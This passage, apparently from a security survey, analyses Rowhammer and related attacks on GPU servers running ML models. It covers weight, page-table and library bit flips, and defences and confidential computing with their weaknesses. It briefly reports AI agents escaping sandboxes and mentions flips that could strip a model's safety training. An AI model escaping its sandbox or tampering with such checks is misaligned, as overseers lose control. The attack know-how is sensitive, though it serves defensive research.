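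The researchers advise operators not to share a GPU between customers who don't trust each other, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). The Next Web notes that this advice conflicts with the business of smaller cloud companies, which rent out shared GPUs by the hour. Giving every customer a separate GPU would raise prices.

Attackers can also escape from a container through ordinary software flaws, without needing a hardware fault. The security company Wiz found a flaw called NVIDIAScape in the toolkit that gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs. An attacker could use it to take full control of the host, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against Nvidia GPU*. Another company, Trend Micro, found problems with NVIDIA's patch for a critical flaw in the same toolkit. Threat models that assume up-to-date software exclude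 such flaws once a working patch exists, but operators still have to install it.

### Partitioned and virtual GPUs

MIG divides a GPU into hardware partitions, each with its own processor cores and its own share of memory. Operators use it mainly on server cards with HBM. Lin and colleagues knew of no Rowhammer attack on such cards, so they didn't study MIG.

How well MIG would resist a Rowhammer attack depends on details that nobody seems to have tested publicly. If each partition has its own memory channels, no customer's memory rows are next to another's, so customers can't hammer across the boundary. A customer might still be able to hammer page tables inside their own partition, and a corrupted entry could then point outside it. The card would have to reject that address to keep the partitions separate.

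A virtual GPU gives a virtual machine a share of a physical card. Some configurations don't support unified virtual memory, including those in which several virtual GPUs take turns on one card and those that let the operator move a running virtual machine to another host. Lin and colleagues say their attack doesn't work in either case.

This is unusually close to what weight-attack papers assume. An attacker could perhaps still flip bits in a neighbour's weights, but could not reach the page tables the way GPUBreach does. However, this protection is a side effect of a missing feature, and Hu and colleagues' method using large pages might get around it.

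### A whole GPU in a rented virtual machine

Cloud customers often rent a virtual machine with a dedicated GPU. NVIDIA's driver runs in the customer's guest kernel, and the IOMMU lets the card access only that virtual machine's memory. A page-table attack on the card should therefore lead only to root in the virtual machine, which the customer usually has already. An attacker would need another flaw, such as a hypervisor bug, to reach the provider's systems.

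The customer is more exposed if other people can run code in the virtual machine. For example, a company might rent one and use containers to serve its own clients, but this setup has all the problems of a shared card. A model that runs on the processor also depends on the host's defences, because other customers' virtual machines may use the same DRAM.

Renting gives an attacker time to study a card. *GPUThor* did much of its hammering on rented GPUs. Weak cells stay weak when a card passes to the next customer, and a memory bank that has run out of spare rows keeps its faulty rows even after a restart. A customer could therefore receive a card whose spare rows an earlier customer has used up, but the earlier customer would need access to the card again to attack the new one.

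*GPUThor* also points out a risk to NVIDIA. Two of the four cards tested had enough double flips in one bank to count as defective under the company's replacement policy, so a dishonest owner could hammer a card to get a new one for free.

### Customers who send only prompts

Customers of a closed API, such as the one behind a commercial chatbot, send text and get text back. The provider's software determines which memory addresses are read, and the prompt mostly affects the numbers that the software processes, so customers have no direct way to hammer a chosen memory row.

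Ordinary use also reads each DRAM row far too rarely to flip bits by accident. A model that generates 50 tokens (words or parts of words) per second reads most of its weights about 50 times a second, or 1.6 times in each 32-millisecond refresh window. Even if each pass activated a row ten times, that row would be activated only 16 times per window. Hu and colleagues needed about 8,500 activations to flip the weakest cells on an A6000, roughly 500 times as many. More customers wouldn't raise the count much, because servers usually process many requests in a single pass through the weights. Small pieces of data that the server reads more often tend to stay in the GPU's cache, so reading them usually doesn't activate a DRAM row.

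Attackers have hammered memory remotely in other settings. Lin and colleagues mention Throwhammer, which worked over a network, and Rowhammer.js, which ran as JavaScript in a web browser. Throwhammer relied on network cards that let one computer access another's memory directly, which an ordinary API doesn't let its customers do.

A service is more exposed if it runs code for its customers, as many AI agents do. Code in a sandbox on the model's host could hammer the host's DRAM, and also the GPU's memory if the sandbox has access to the GPU. An agent that browses the web might also run JavaScript from a malicious site. Providers can avoid these risks by running the sandbox and browser on a separate machine from the model.

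A sandbox on the same host may also fail for other reasons. According to The Next Web, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a lab for hacking exercises. A month later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke out of its sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, and neither escape required a hardware flaw.

If a bug in the serving software let someone who can only send prompts run their own code on the server, they would become a local attacker, just like a customer who is allowed to run code. Serving software does have flaws, and SecurityWeek reports that NVIDIA has patched more than a dozen in its own, Triton Inference Server.

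An API provider may also run its models on rented hardware. Its customers still can't hammer the memory, but other users of the same card might be able to.

| Way of serving | Who can run code on the GPU | Usual memory | What a page-table attack on the GPU could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-user workstation | The owner, and any software they install | GDDR | Root on the host |
| Containers with time-slicing or MPS | Every customer on the card | GDDR or HBM | Root on the host, and so every container |
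| MIG | The customer in each partition | Mostly HBM | Unknown |
| Virtual GPUs | The customer in each virtual machine | Mostly HBM | Unknown, but GPUBreach fails without unified virtual memory |
| Whole GPU in a virtual machine | One customer | GDDR or HBM | Probably root in that virtual machine only |
| Closed API | The provider | Mostly HBM | Nothing directly, unless customers can run code |

Researchers have demonstrated the results in the first two rows only on cards with GDDR6.

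### Where HBM stands

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that flips bits in HBM on a working GPU. The attempts on an A100 in *GPUHammer* and on an A30 in *GPUThor* both failed. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also reports no flips on cards with HBM2e, a newer version of HBM.

Laboratory tests show that HBM cells can flip. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) tested six HBM2 chips on programmable circuit boards that let them control the memory directly, and found flips in every row they tested. The weakest row needed about 14,500 activations of each neighbouring row, which took 1.3 milliseconds. This is in the same range as the GDDR6 cards, so if HBM cells on GPUs are similar, weaker hammering seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

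In the worst row, 247 of 8,192 bits flipped, an average of almost four in every 16 bytes, which is well beyond what SECDED can correct. Olgun and colleagues think this many flips would probably be enough for an attacker to gain extra privileges on a real system.

However, their main tests were much easier than attacking a real GPU. They turned off ECC, and they also turned off the normal refreshes, which disabled the chips' known defences against hammering. A real GPU keeps refreshing its memory, and its caches and memory controller can prevent repeated reads from reaching the DRAM.

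The team separately studied one chip's built-in defence, which looks for the first row that opens after each of its own protective refreshes and for any row that accounts for more than half the activations between two ordinary refreshes. They designed an access pattern that reliably bypassed the defence.

The researchers also tested RowPress, a related effect that an attacker triggers by keeping a row open for longer. Keeping rows open for the maximum time that the HBM2 standard allows reduced the number of activations needed by a factor of more than 200 on average. A program on a GPU has much less control over how long a row stays open than they had on their test boards.

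The failed attacks on HBM cards are reassuring, but researchers tried them on few cards and none with HBM3, the type of memory in many newer data-centre GPUs. SecurityWeek notes that large-scale testing of GPU memory is expensive because manufacturers solder it to the card. Attacks can also improve quickly, as they did on the A6000.

If attackers manage to flip bits in HBM, newer server cards should limit some of the damage by confining errors to one program. Some Blackwell cards can also replace a whole memory channel after repeated failures. *GPUThor* predicts that this would slow an attack but not stop it.

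HBM gives only limited support to the trusted-kernel assumption because, like most memory hardware, it protects weights and page tables in the same way. A paper that simulates a weight attack on an HBM card has to assume that someone will find a way to flip bits in HBM, so it should also explain why the page tables would stay safe.

### The cost of ECC

ECC uses 6.25 percent of GDDR memory, which is 3 GB on a 48 GB card, enough to hold 1.5 billion 16-bit weights. ECC also slows the card by up to 10 percent. At that maximum, an operator who needed 100 cards without ECC would need about 111 with it.

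Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The *GPUThor* team warned its own cloud provider, which gave customers no way to turn ECC on.

ECC is still worth having, because it stopped the earlier GPU attacks and makes GPUThor take days instead of minutes.

### NVIDIA's notices and attacks in the wild

NVIDIA published its first notice about Rowhammer on GPUs in July 2025, after *GPUHammer*. The Hacker News quotes the company as saying the researchers had shown that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA advised customers to make sure ECC was on for workstation and data-centre products in generations ranging from Volta to Blackwell. This advice doesn't show that researchers have flipped bits on all those products.

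The *GPUThor* researchers told NVIDIA about their attack on 29 April 2026, almost four months before the company's second notice. According to OSG, that notice suggests combining ECC with the IOMMU, using data-centre products where security matters most, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing how customers share GPUs. OSG told its members to deal with shared systems first and warned that updating the driver would not fully solve the problem.

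NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the route to the host. This is true of *GPUThor*'s attack with double flips, but not of its attack with a triple flip. The advice to use data-centre products fits the evidence better, since nobody has reported flips on them, though they cost more.

There appear to be no public reports of criminals or spies using Rowhammer against GPUs. TechSpot wrote in July 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting the weakness, and no later report seems to contradict this. But an attack could be hard to recognise, because the card doesn't record corrected errors when ECC is off, and repeated crashes with ECC on could look like failing hardware. The code for GPUHammer and GPUBreach is already public, and the *GPUThor* team planned to release its own on 15 November 2026, so attackers no longer have to develop these methods from scratch.

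## Do weight checks and confidential computing help if the kernel falls?

A check on a model's weights helps after a kernel takeover only if the attacker can't tamper with the check. Most published checks run as ordinary software on the same machine as the model. An attacker with kernel rights can edit that software, the data it relies on or the result it reports.

### Hashes of the weights

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of a model's most sensitive layers before deployment. While the model runs, the defence hashes the same layers again and raises an alarm if the hashes differ, so that the owner can reload the weights.

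The hash uses a table *T* of the numbers from 0 to 255 in shuffled order. For each byte *x* of the weights, the current hash *h* becomes *T*[*h* XOR *x*]. Since no number appears in the table twice, two different hashes stay different as long as the remaining bytes are the same. The check therefore always detects a change to a single 8-bit weight. If several weights in a layer change, a later change can cancel an earlier one, with a probability of 1 in 256.

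Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran 50 simulated attacks on each of six image classifiers. Hashing between one and five layers was enough to detect every attack, with no false alarms, and added less than 1 percent to the running time.

The defence relies on keeping the hashes in memory on the processor chip, where the attacker can't change them, and on reading the weights in a secret order. Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that the hashes would be safe from Rowhammer even in DRAM, because they take up less than 5 KB. But as with page tables, small size is little protection if an attacker can get the hashes placed on a weak cell. An attacker who already controls the kernel doesn't need a weak cell, and can make the comparison succeed every time.

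Hashing only some layers can also miss changes to the others. Abumandour and colleagues point out that HASHTAG picks the layers that a gradient-based search would attack, whereas their own attack on biases and similar values doesn't use gradients. They didn't test it against HASHTAG. Hashing every layer should catch these changes, but it takes more computation.

### Encodings, decoys and early exits

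Other defences make useful bit flips harder to find. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) stores each weight as a longer pattern of bits. In ordinary 4-bit storage, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so a single flip turns 5 into −3. In the paper's example, the same change takes seven flips with DeepNcode. Attacks needed up to 7.6 times as many flips on models with 4-bit weights and up to 12.4 times as many on models with 8-bit weights. The encoding increases the model's memory use by at least 50 percent.

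The code that decodes the weights has to stay intact. Velčický and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because small devices usually keep programs in flash memory, which Rowhammer doesn't affect. Servers run programs from DRAM or GPU memory, so that reasoning doesn't apply to them. An attacker with kernel rights could also leave the decoder unchanged and write harmful weights in the correct encoding.

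*NeuroPots*, by Liu, Yin and colleagues, adds decoys to the model. It increases the output of a few neurons so that an attacker's search ranks the weights leading out of them as especially damaging to change. The defence then needs to check only these decoy weights, about 0.5 percent of the total in the ResNet-34 classifier, and can restore them from a backup. It missed almost no attacks, and on ResNet-34 it added 0.69 milliseconds to a 14-millisecond calculation.

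An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them, and Liu and colleagues don't expect to restore the model's accuracy in that case. They also assume the attacker can't reach the checking program or the backup weights. They suggest putting both in a trusted execution environment such as Intel's SGX, whose protected memory even the kernel can't read.

Aegis, by Wang and colleagues, defends against attacks that change a model's answer only for certain inputs. It adds small classifiers partway through the network and randomly selects which of them may give the answer, so an attacker who has tampered with the last layer can't be sure that the model will use it. This cut the success rate of such attacks by a factor of five to ten.

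Unlike many other defences, Aegis doesn't need a separate trusted program, but it relies on random numbers that the attacker can't predict. An attacker who controls the kernel could read or replace those numbers, or change all the classifiers. Wang and colleagues say they want to make attacks harder and don't expect to prevent them all.

The same paper shows that a defence against one attack can make another easier. Reducing every weight to −1 or +1 makes it much harder to wreck a model completely, but one attack that plants a hidden trigger needed only 50 bit flips on such a model, compared with 206 on the ordinary version.

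### Checking the code as well

Some developers compile a model into a standalone program that contains its own instructions for every calculation. Attackers can flip bits in those instructions instead of the weights. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) reports that such an attack takes 1.4 flips on average, compared with about 12 to 24 for earlier attacks on weights.

In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) flipped every instruction bit in 13 compiled image classifiers, one at a time. On average, flipping any one of 2.9 percent of the bits reduced a model to random guessing. Storing the weights as small integers gave little protection, because the instructions were just as fragile. A single flip could also make a function return before the program compared checksums, so even a sound checksum would detect nothing.

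The BitShield defence checks how the model reaches its answers. For each input, it calculates how the last layer would have to change to turn the answer into a random guess. It raises an alarm if the size of this change is outside the range for normal inputs. BitShield also uses a checksum of the program's instructions as a key to unscramble numbers that this calculation needs. If an attacker changes an instruction, the resulting wrong key corrupts the calculation, which should set off the alarm.

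BitShield stopped 97.5 percent of 7,500 simulated attacks and slowed the models by an average of 2.5 percent. About 63 percent of the attacks triggered one of its checks. Most of the others failed because the simulated attacker, who knew how BitShield worked, couldn't find suitable bits that would avoid detection. BitShield stopped every attack on instructions, but 7.5 percent of attacks on weights succeeded.

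These results are for an attacker who can flip only weak memory cells. With kernel access, an attacker could change as many instructions as needed. Chen and colleagues also leave it to the user's software to compare the final number with the normal range, and the attacker could change that software.

An older attack defeats programs that check their own instructions. In 2005, Glenn Wurster, Paul van Oorschot and Anil Somayaji altered a kernel so that reading an address returned the original instructions, but the processor executed modified ones from the same address. A checksum reads instructions as data, so it would still match.

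### One changed branch in cuBLAS

GPUBreach's tampering with NVIDIA's cuBLAS library shows why checking the weights isn't enough. When Lin and colleagues replaced a single branch instruction with one that does nothing, all five of their image classifiers fell to about 0.1 percent accuracy, no better than random guessing:

| Classifier | Accuracy before the change | Effect on running time |
|---|---|---|
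| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 6.6% faster |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 2.9% faster |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 4.3% faster |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 6.6% faster |
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 1.3% slower |

The models kept running and returned valid class names, and none of their weights changed.

After this attack, HASHTAG's hashes would still match, NeuroPots' decoys would be intact, and DeepNcode would decode every weight correctly. Aegis's extra classifiers would probably fail with the rest of the model, since they would normally use the same library. BitShield covers instructions, but only in compiled models that contain all their own code. Abumandour and colleagues note that this excludes the many models that run in general software such as PyTorch.

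Attackers can also target libraries without first taking over page tables. An earlier attack, FrameFlip, flipped bits in a linear-algebra library that several programs on the processor shared. Checks that cover only weights therefore miss such changes even when the kernel is intact.

Hashing the library too may not help, because an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables could direct the hashing program to a clean copy. Sending the model a few images with known answers is a more practical test. It would quickly reveal the cuBLAS change but could easily miss an attack that affects only certain inputs.

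Detecting damage doesn't repair it, either. Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve, which checks a model's answers against those of a smaller model and reruns the calculation if they disagree. After 20 flips in each model, DeepDyve flagged more than 96 percent of inputs, but rerunning a damaged model couldn't produce the right answer. Similarly, reloading the weights wouldn't repair cuBLAS.

### Moving trust away from the host kernel

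Putting only the checking program in a protected area, as Liu and colleagues suggest, doesn't fully solve the problem because the kernel still controls which data the program receives. The kernel could supply clean weights for the check while the model uses altered ones. To prevent this, the model has to run inside the protected area too.

Confidential virtual machines make this possible for large programs. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host kernel can't read, and it stops the host from writing to the machine's private pages. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, keeps a table that records the owner of each physical page, and the processor checks it after the normal page-table walk. If an attacker corrupts a host page-table entry so that it points to a private page, the processor should still block writes to that page.

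Attackers can then target the ownership table itself. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich presented RMPocalypse, an attack in which a malicious host broke the protection by overwriting eight bytes of the table while the processor was setting it up.

Inside the virtual machine, the guest kernel still manages page tables and can access everything. If an attacker's program runs in the same virtual machine as the model, confidential computing doesn't separate them. The model's owner still has to assume that the kernel can be trusted, but now that means the guest kernel.

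A customer can use attestation to check what is running before sending any secrets. The processor measures the software that the virtual machine loads at startup and signs the result. The customer releases the key to the model's weights only if the result matches the expected value. But because the measurement is taken at startup, it doesn't change if a bit flips later.

On NVIDIA's H100, the first of its GPUs to fully support confidential computing, the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data that passes between them. The GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) isn't encrypted, because it is in the same package as the processor and is hard to tap. If an attacker found a way to flip bits in HBM, they could change unencrypted weights and page-table entries, and only ECC would be there to catch the errors.

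Nobody appears to have tried GPUBreach in this setting. Lin and colleagues note that GPU confidential computing supports unified virtual memory, which their attack needs. They also cite a study in which details of the messages between processor and GPU leaked information despite the protection.

### Why encryption alone doesn't stop a bit flip

Memory encryption usually uses AES, which works on blocks of 16 bytes. If an attacker flips one bit of an encrypted block, the processor still decrypts it, but about half of the resulting 128 bits will be wrong, and the attacker can't choose which.

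Memory encryption makes page-table attacks much harder. Each encrypted block holds two page-table entries. On a machine with 16 GB of memory, only 22 of the 40 bits in a valid entry's page-frame number can be 1, and the other 18 must be 0. A random entry therefore has a 1 in 262,144 (2^18) chance of pointing to memory that exists. Without encryption, the chance after a random bit flip was about 34 percent.

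The effect on weights can be the opposite. A block holds eight 16-bit floating-point weights, which are usually smaller than 1 in magnitude. After a flip, all eight become random. A random number in this format has a 9 in 32 chance of having a magnitude of at least 256 or being infinite or invalid. The chance that this happens to at least one of the eight is

1 − (23/32)^8 ≈ 93 percent.

An attacker who only wants to wreck the model would no longer need to hit the top exponent bit, because flipping any bit in the block would probably be enough. Attacks that need particular changes, such as those that remove a language model's safety training, would become much harder. These figures come only from arithmetic, and an attack on a real machine might turn out differently.

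Integrity protection stores a message authentication code (MAC) with the data and checks it on every read, as PT-Guard does for page-table entries. TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, can use a 28-bit MAC, which gives a random change about a one in 268 million chance of passing the check. If the check fails, the processor rejects the data and the virtual machine stops.

The attacker can then cause a crash but can't change the model's answers. Even a crash can be serious. In *SGX-Bomb* (2017), Yeongjin Jang and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip a bit in SGX's integrity-protected memory, and the whole processor locked up until someone restarted the machine.

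TDX can also run without these MACs, and SEV-SNP doesn't use them for memory. SEV-SNP protects integrity only through the ownership checks, which stop forbidden writes by software but don't detect a bit that flips in the memory chip. A paper that relies on confidential computing should therefore say whether the memory has cryptographic integrity protection.

### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

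Someone with physical access to a server can attack confidential computing through the connection between processor and memory. In *Battering RAM* (2025), Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues built a $50 circuit board that fits between the processor and DDR4 memory. The board passes the machine's startup checks by behaving normally, then redirects protected addresses to memory locations the attacker controls. This let them read and change SGX memory and defeat SEV-SNP's attestation.

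*WireTap* (2025), by Alex Seto and colleagues, only recorded the encrypted data going to DDR4 memory. SGX on servers encrypts a value the same way each time it is written to the same address, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and use them to recover the machine's attestation key. *TEE.fail* (2025), by Jalen Chuang and colleagues, extended this approach to DDR5 and to both TDX and SEV-SNP, with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

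An attacker who steals an attestation key from one machine can use it to sign a false statement that an unprotected server elsewhere is a confidential one. A customer who trusts the signature will send their weights to that server. Chuang and colleagues also used forged attestations to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, which depends on the virtual machine's processor as well as the GPU.

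A MAC alone doesn't stop a physical attacker from saving an old block with its MAC and putting both back later, because the MAC will still be correct. To prevent this, the processor also has to keep track of which version is current. Rowhammer can't realistically restore an old block and its MAC.

The 2026 voltage glitch on the GA100 was also a physical attack, but it targeted an older design than the H100, so it is only weak evidence about whether the H100's protection would fail.

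Intel and AMD say that their products aren't meant to stop these attacks on the memory connection. That is reasonable if the threat is another customer on the server, but it is a serious limitation for a model's owner who doesn't trust the data centre's staff.

### Reporting hammering to someone outside

Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks*, accept that some Rowhammer attacks will succeed and try to make sure they are reported to other computers. Their prototype, HammerWatch, adds signs of hammering to a machine's attestation. It gets these signs from ECC memory's error reports and from alerts raised by PRAC, the row counters in some DDR5 memory.

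The machine records each event in a log and also sends it to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. The TPM combines its current value with the new event *m*:

new value = hash(old value, *m*).

Nobody can remove an event from this chain afterwards. Another computer requesting a report sends a random number, which the TPM signs together with the chain's current value. The other computer then recalculates the chain from the log and compares the result with the signed value. An attacker who has just taken over the kernel can suppress new events, but deleting an old one from the log would cause a mismatch.

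The attacker might try to build a new, clean chain. To prevent this, the outside computer sends a secret after each restart. The machine adds the secret to the chain and then deletes it. Without the secret, the attacker can't calculate a convincing replacement.

HammerWatch correctly classified 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious memory-access patterns. But the researchers generated the patterns themselves and simulated both kinds of warning, errors and PRAC alerts, because current memory doesn't make PRAC alerts available to software. Their rule treats a machine as compromised after three errors or three alerts. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that memory faults are more common in data centres, so the rule could flag a healthy server as compromised.

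A restart also clears the TPM's value but doesn't move the weak cells, so an attacker could look for them before a restart and cause fewer errors afterwards. HammerWatch relies on other tools to detect an attacker who remains on the machine across restarts.

The gap is bigger for a GPU server. HammerWatch monitors host memory, but GPUBreach flips bits on the card and then reaches the host through the driver, so the log could show no errors during the whole attack. Adding the card's ECC errors to the log would help, if ECC is on.

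### One server, two threat models

Suppose two companies rent containers on the same server. The first runs an image classifier in PyTorch, and someone at the second wants to ruin its answers. The containers take turns on an RTX A6000 with ECC off and the IOMMU on. The threat model depends on whether the kernel is assumed to stay intact:

| | Kernel stays intact | Kernel can fall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Ordinary programs on the processor and GPU | The same |
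| Attacker's goal | Wrong answers from the classifier | The same |
| Where bits can flip | The classifier's weights | Weights, code and page tables, on the host or the card |
| What is trusted | Processor, host kernel, GPU driver and all page tables | Processor and TPM |
| Result of a successful attack | A few changed weights | Full control of the weights, the code and any check that runs on the server |

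The defences give very different protection in the two cases:

| Defence | Kernel stays intact | Kernel has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| HASHTAG | Detects changes in the layers it hashes | Attacker can fake the result |
| DeepNcode | Makes the attacker flip more bits | Attacker can write new weights in the right encoding |
| NeuroPots | Detects and repairs changes to decoys | Attacker can avoid the decoys or disable the check |
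| Aegis | Makes targeted changes less reliable | Attacker can control which classifier answers |
| BitShield | Doesn't cover this PyTorch model | The same |
| HammerWatch | Reports errors in host memory | Keeps evidence from before the takeover, but can miss flips on the GPU |
| Confidential virtual machine with its own GPU | Keeps the other company off the card | Still protects the model from the host kernel, if the hardware has no flaw |

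The table omits integrity codes on page tables because they act earlier, preventing the kernel from being compromised in this way. They would have to cover the card's page tables as well as the host's.

Only the confidential virtual machine still protects the model's answers after an attacker takes over the host kernel, and it requires a different server. The A6000 doesn't support confidential computing, so the first company would need a newer GPU that it doesn't share. It would also have to keep untrusted programs out of its virtual machine, because they could attack the guest kernel. If the host's memory has no cryptographic integrity protection, the second company could still try to corrupt the parts of the model's software in host DRAM by hammering from its own virtual machine.
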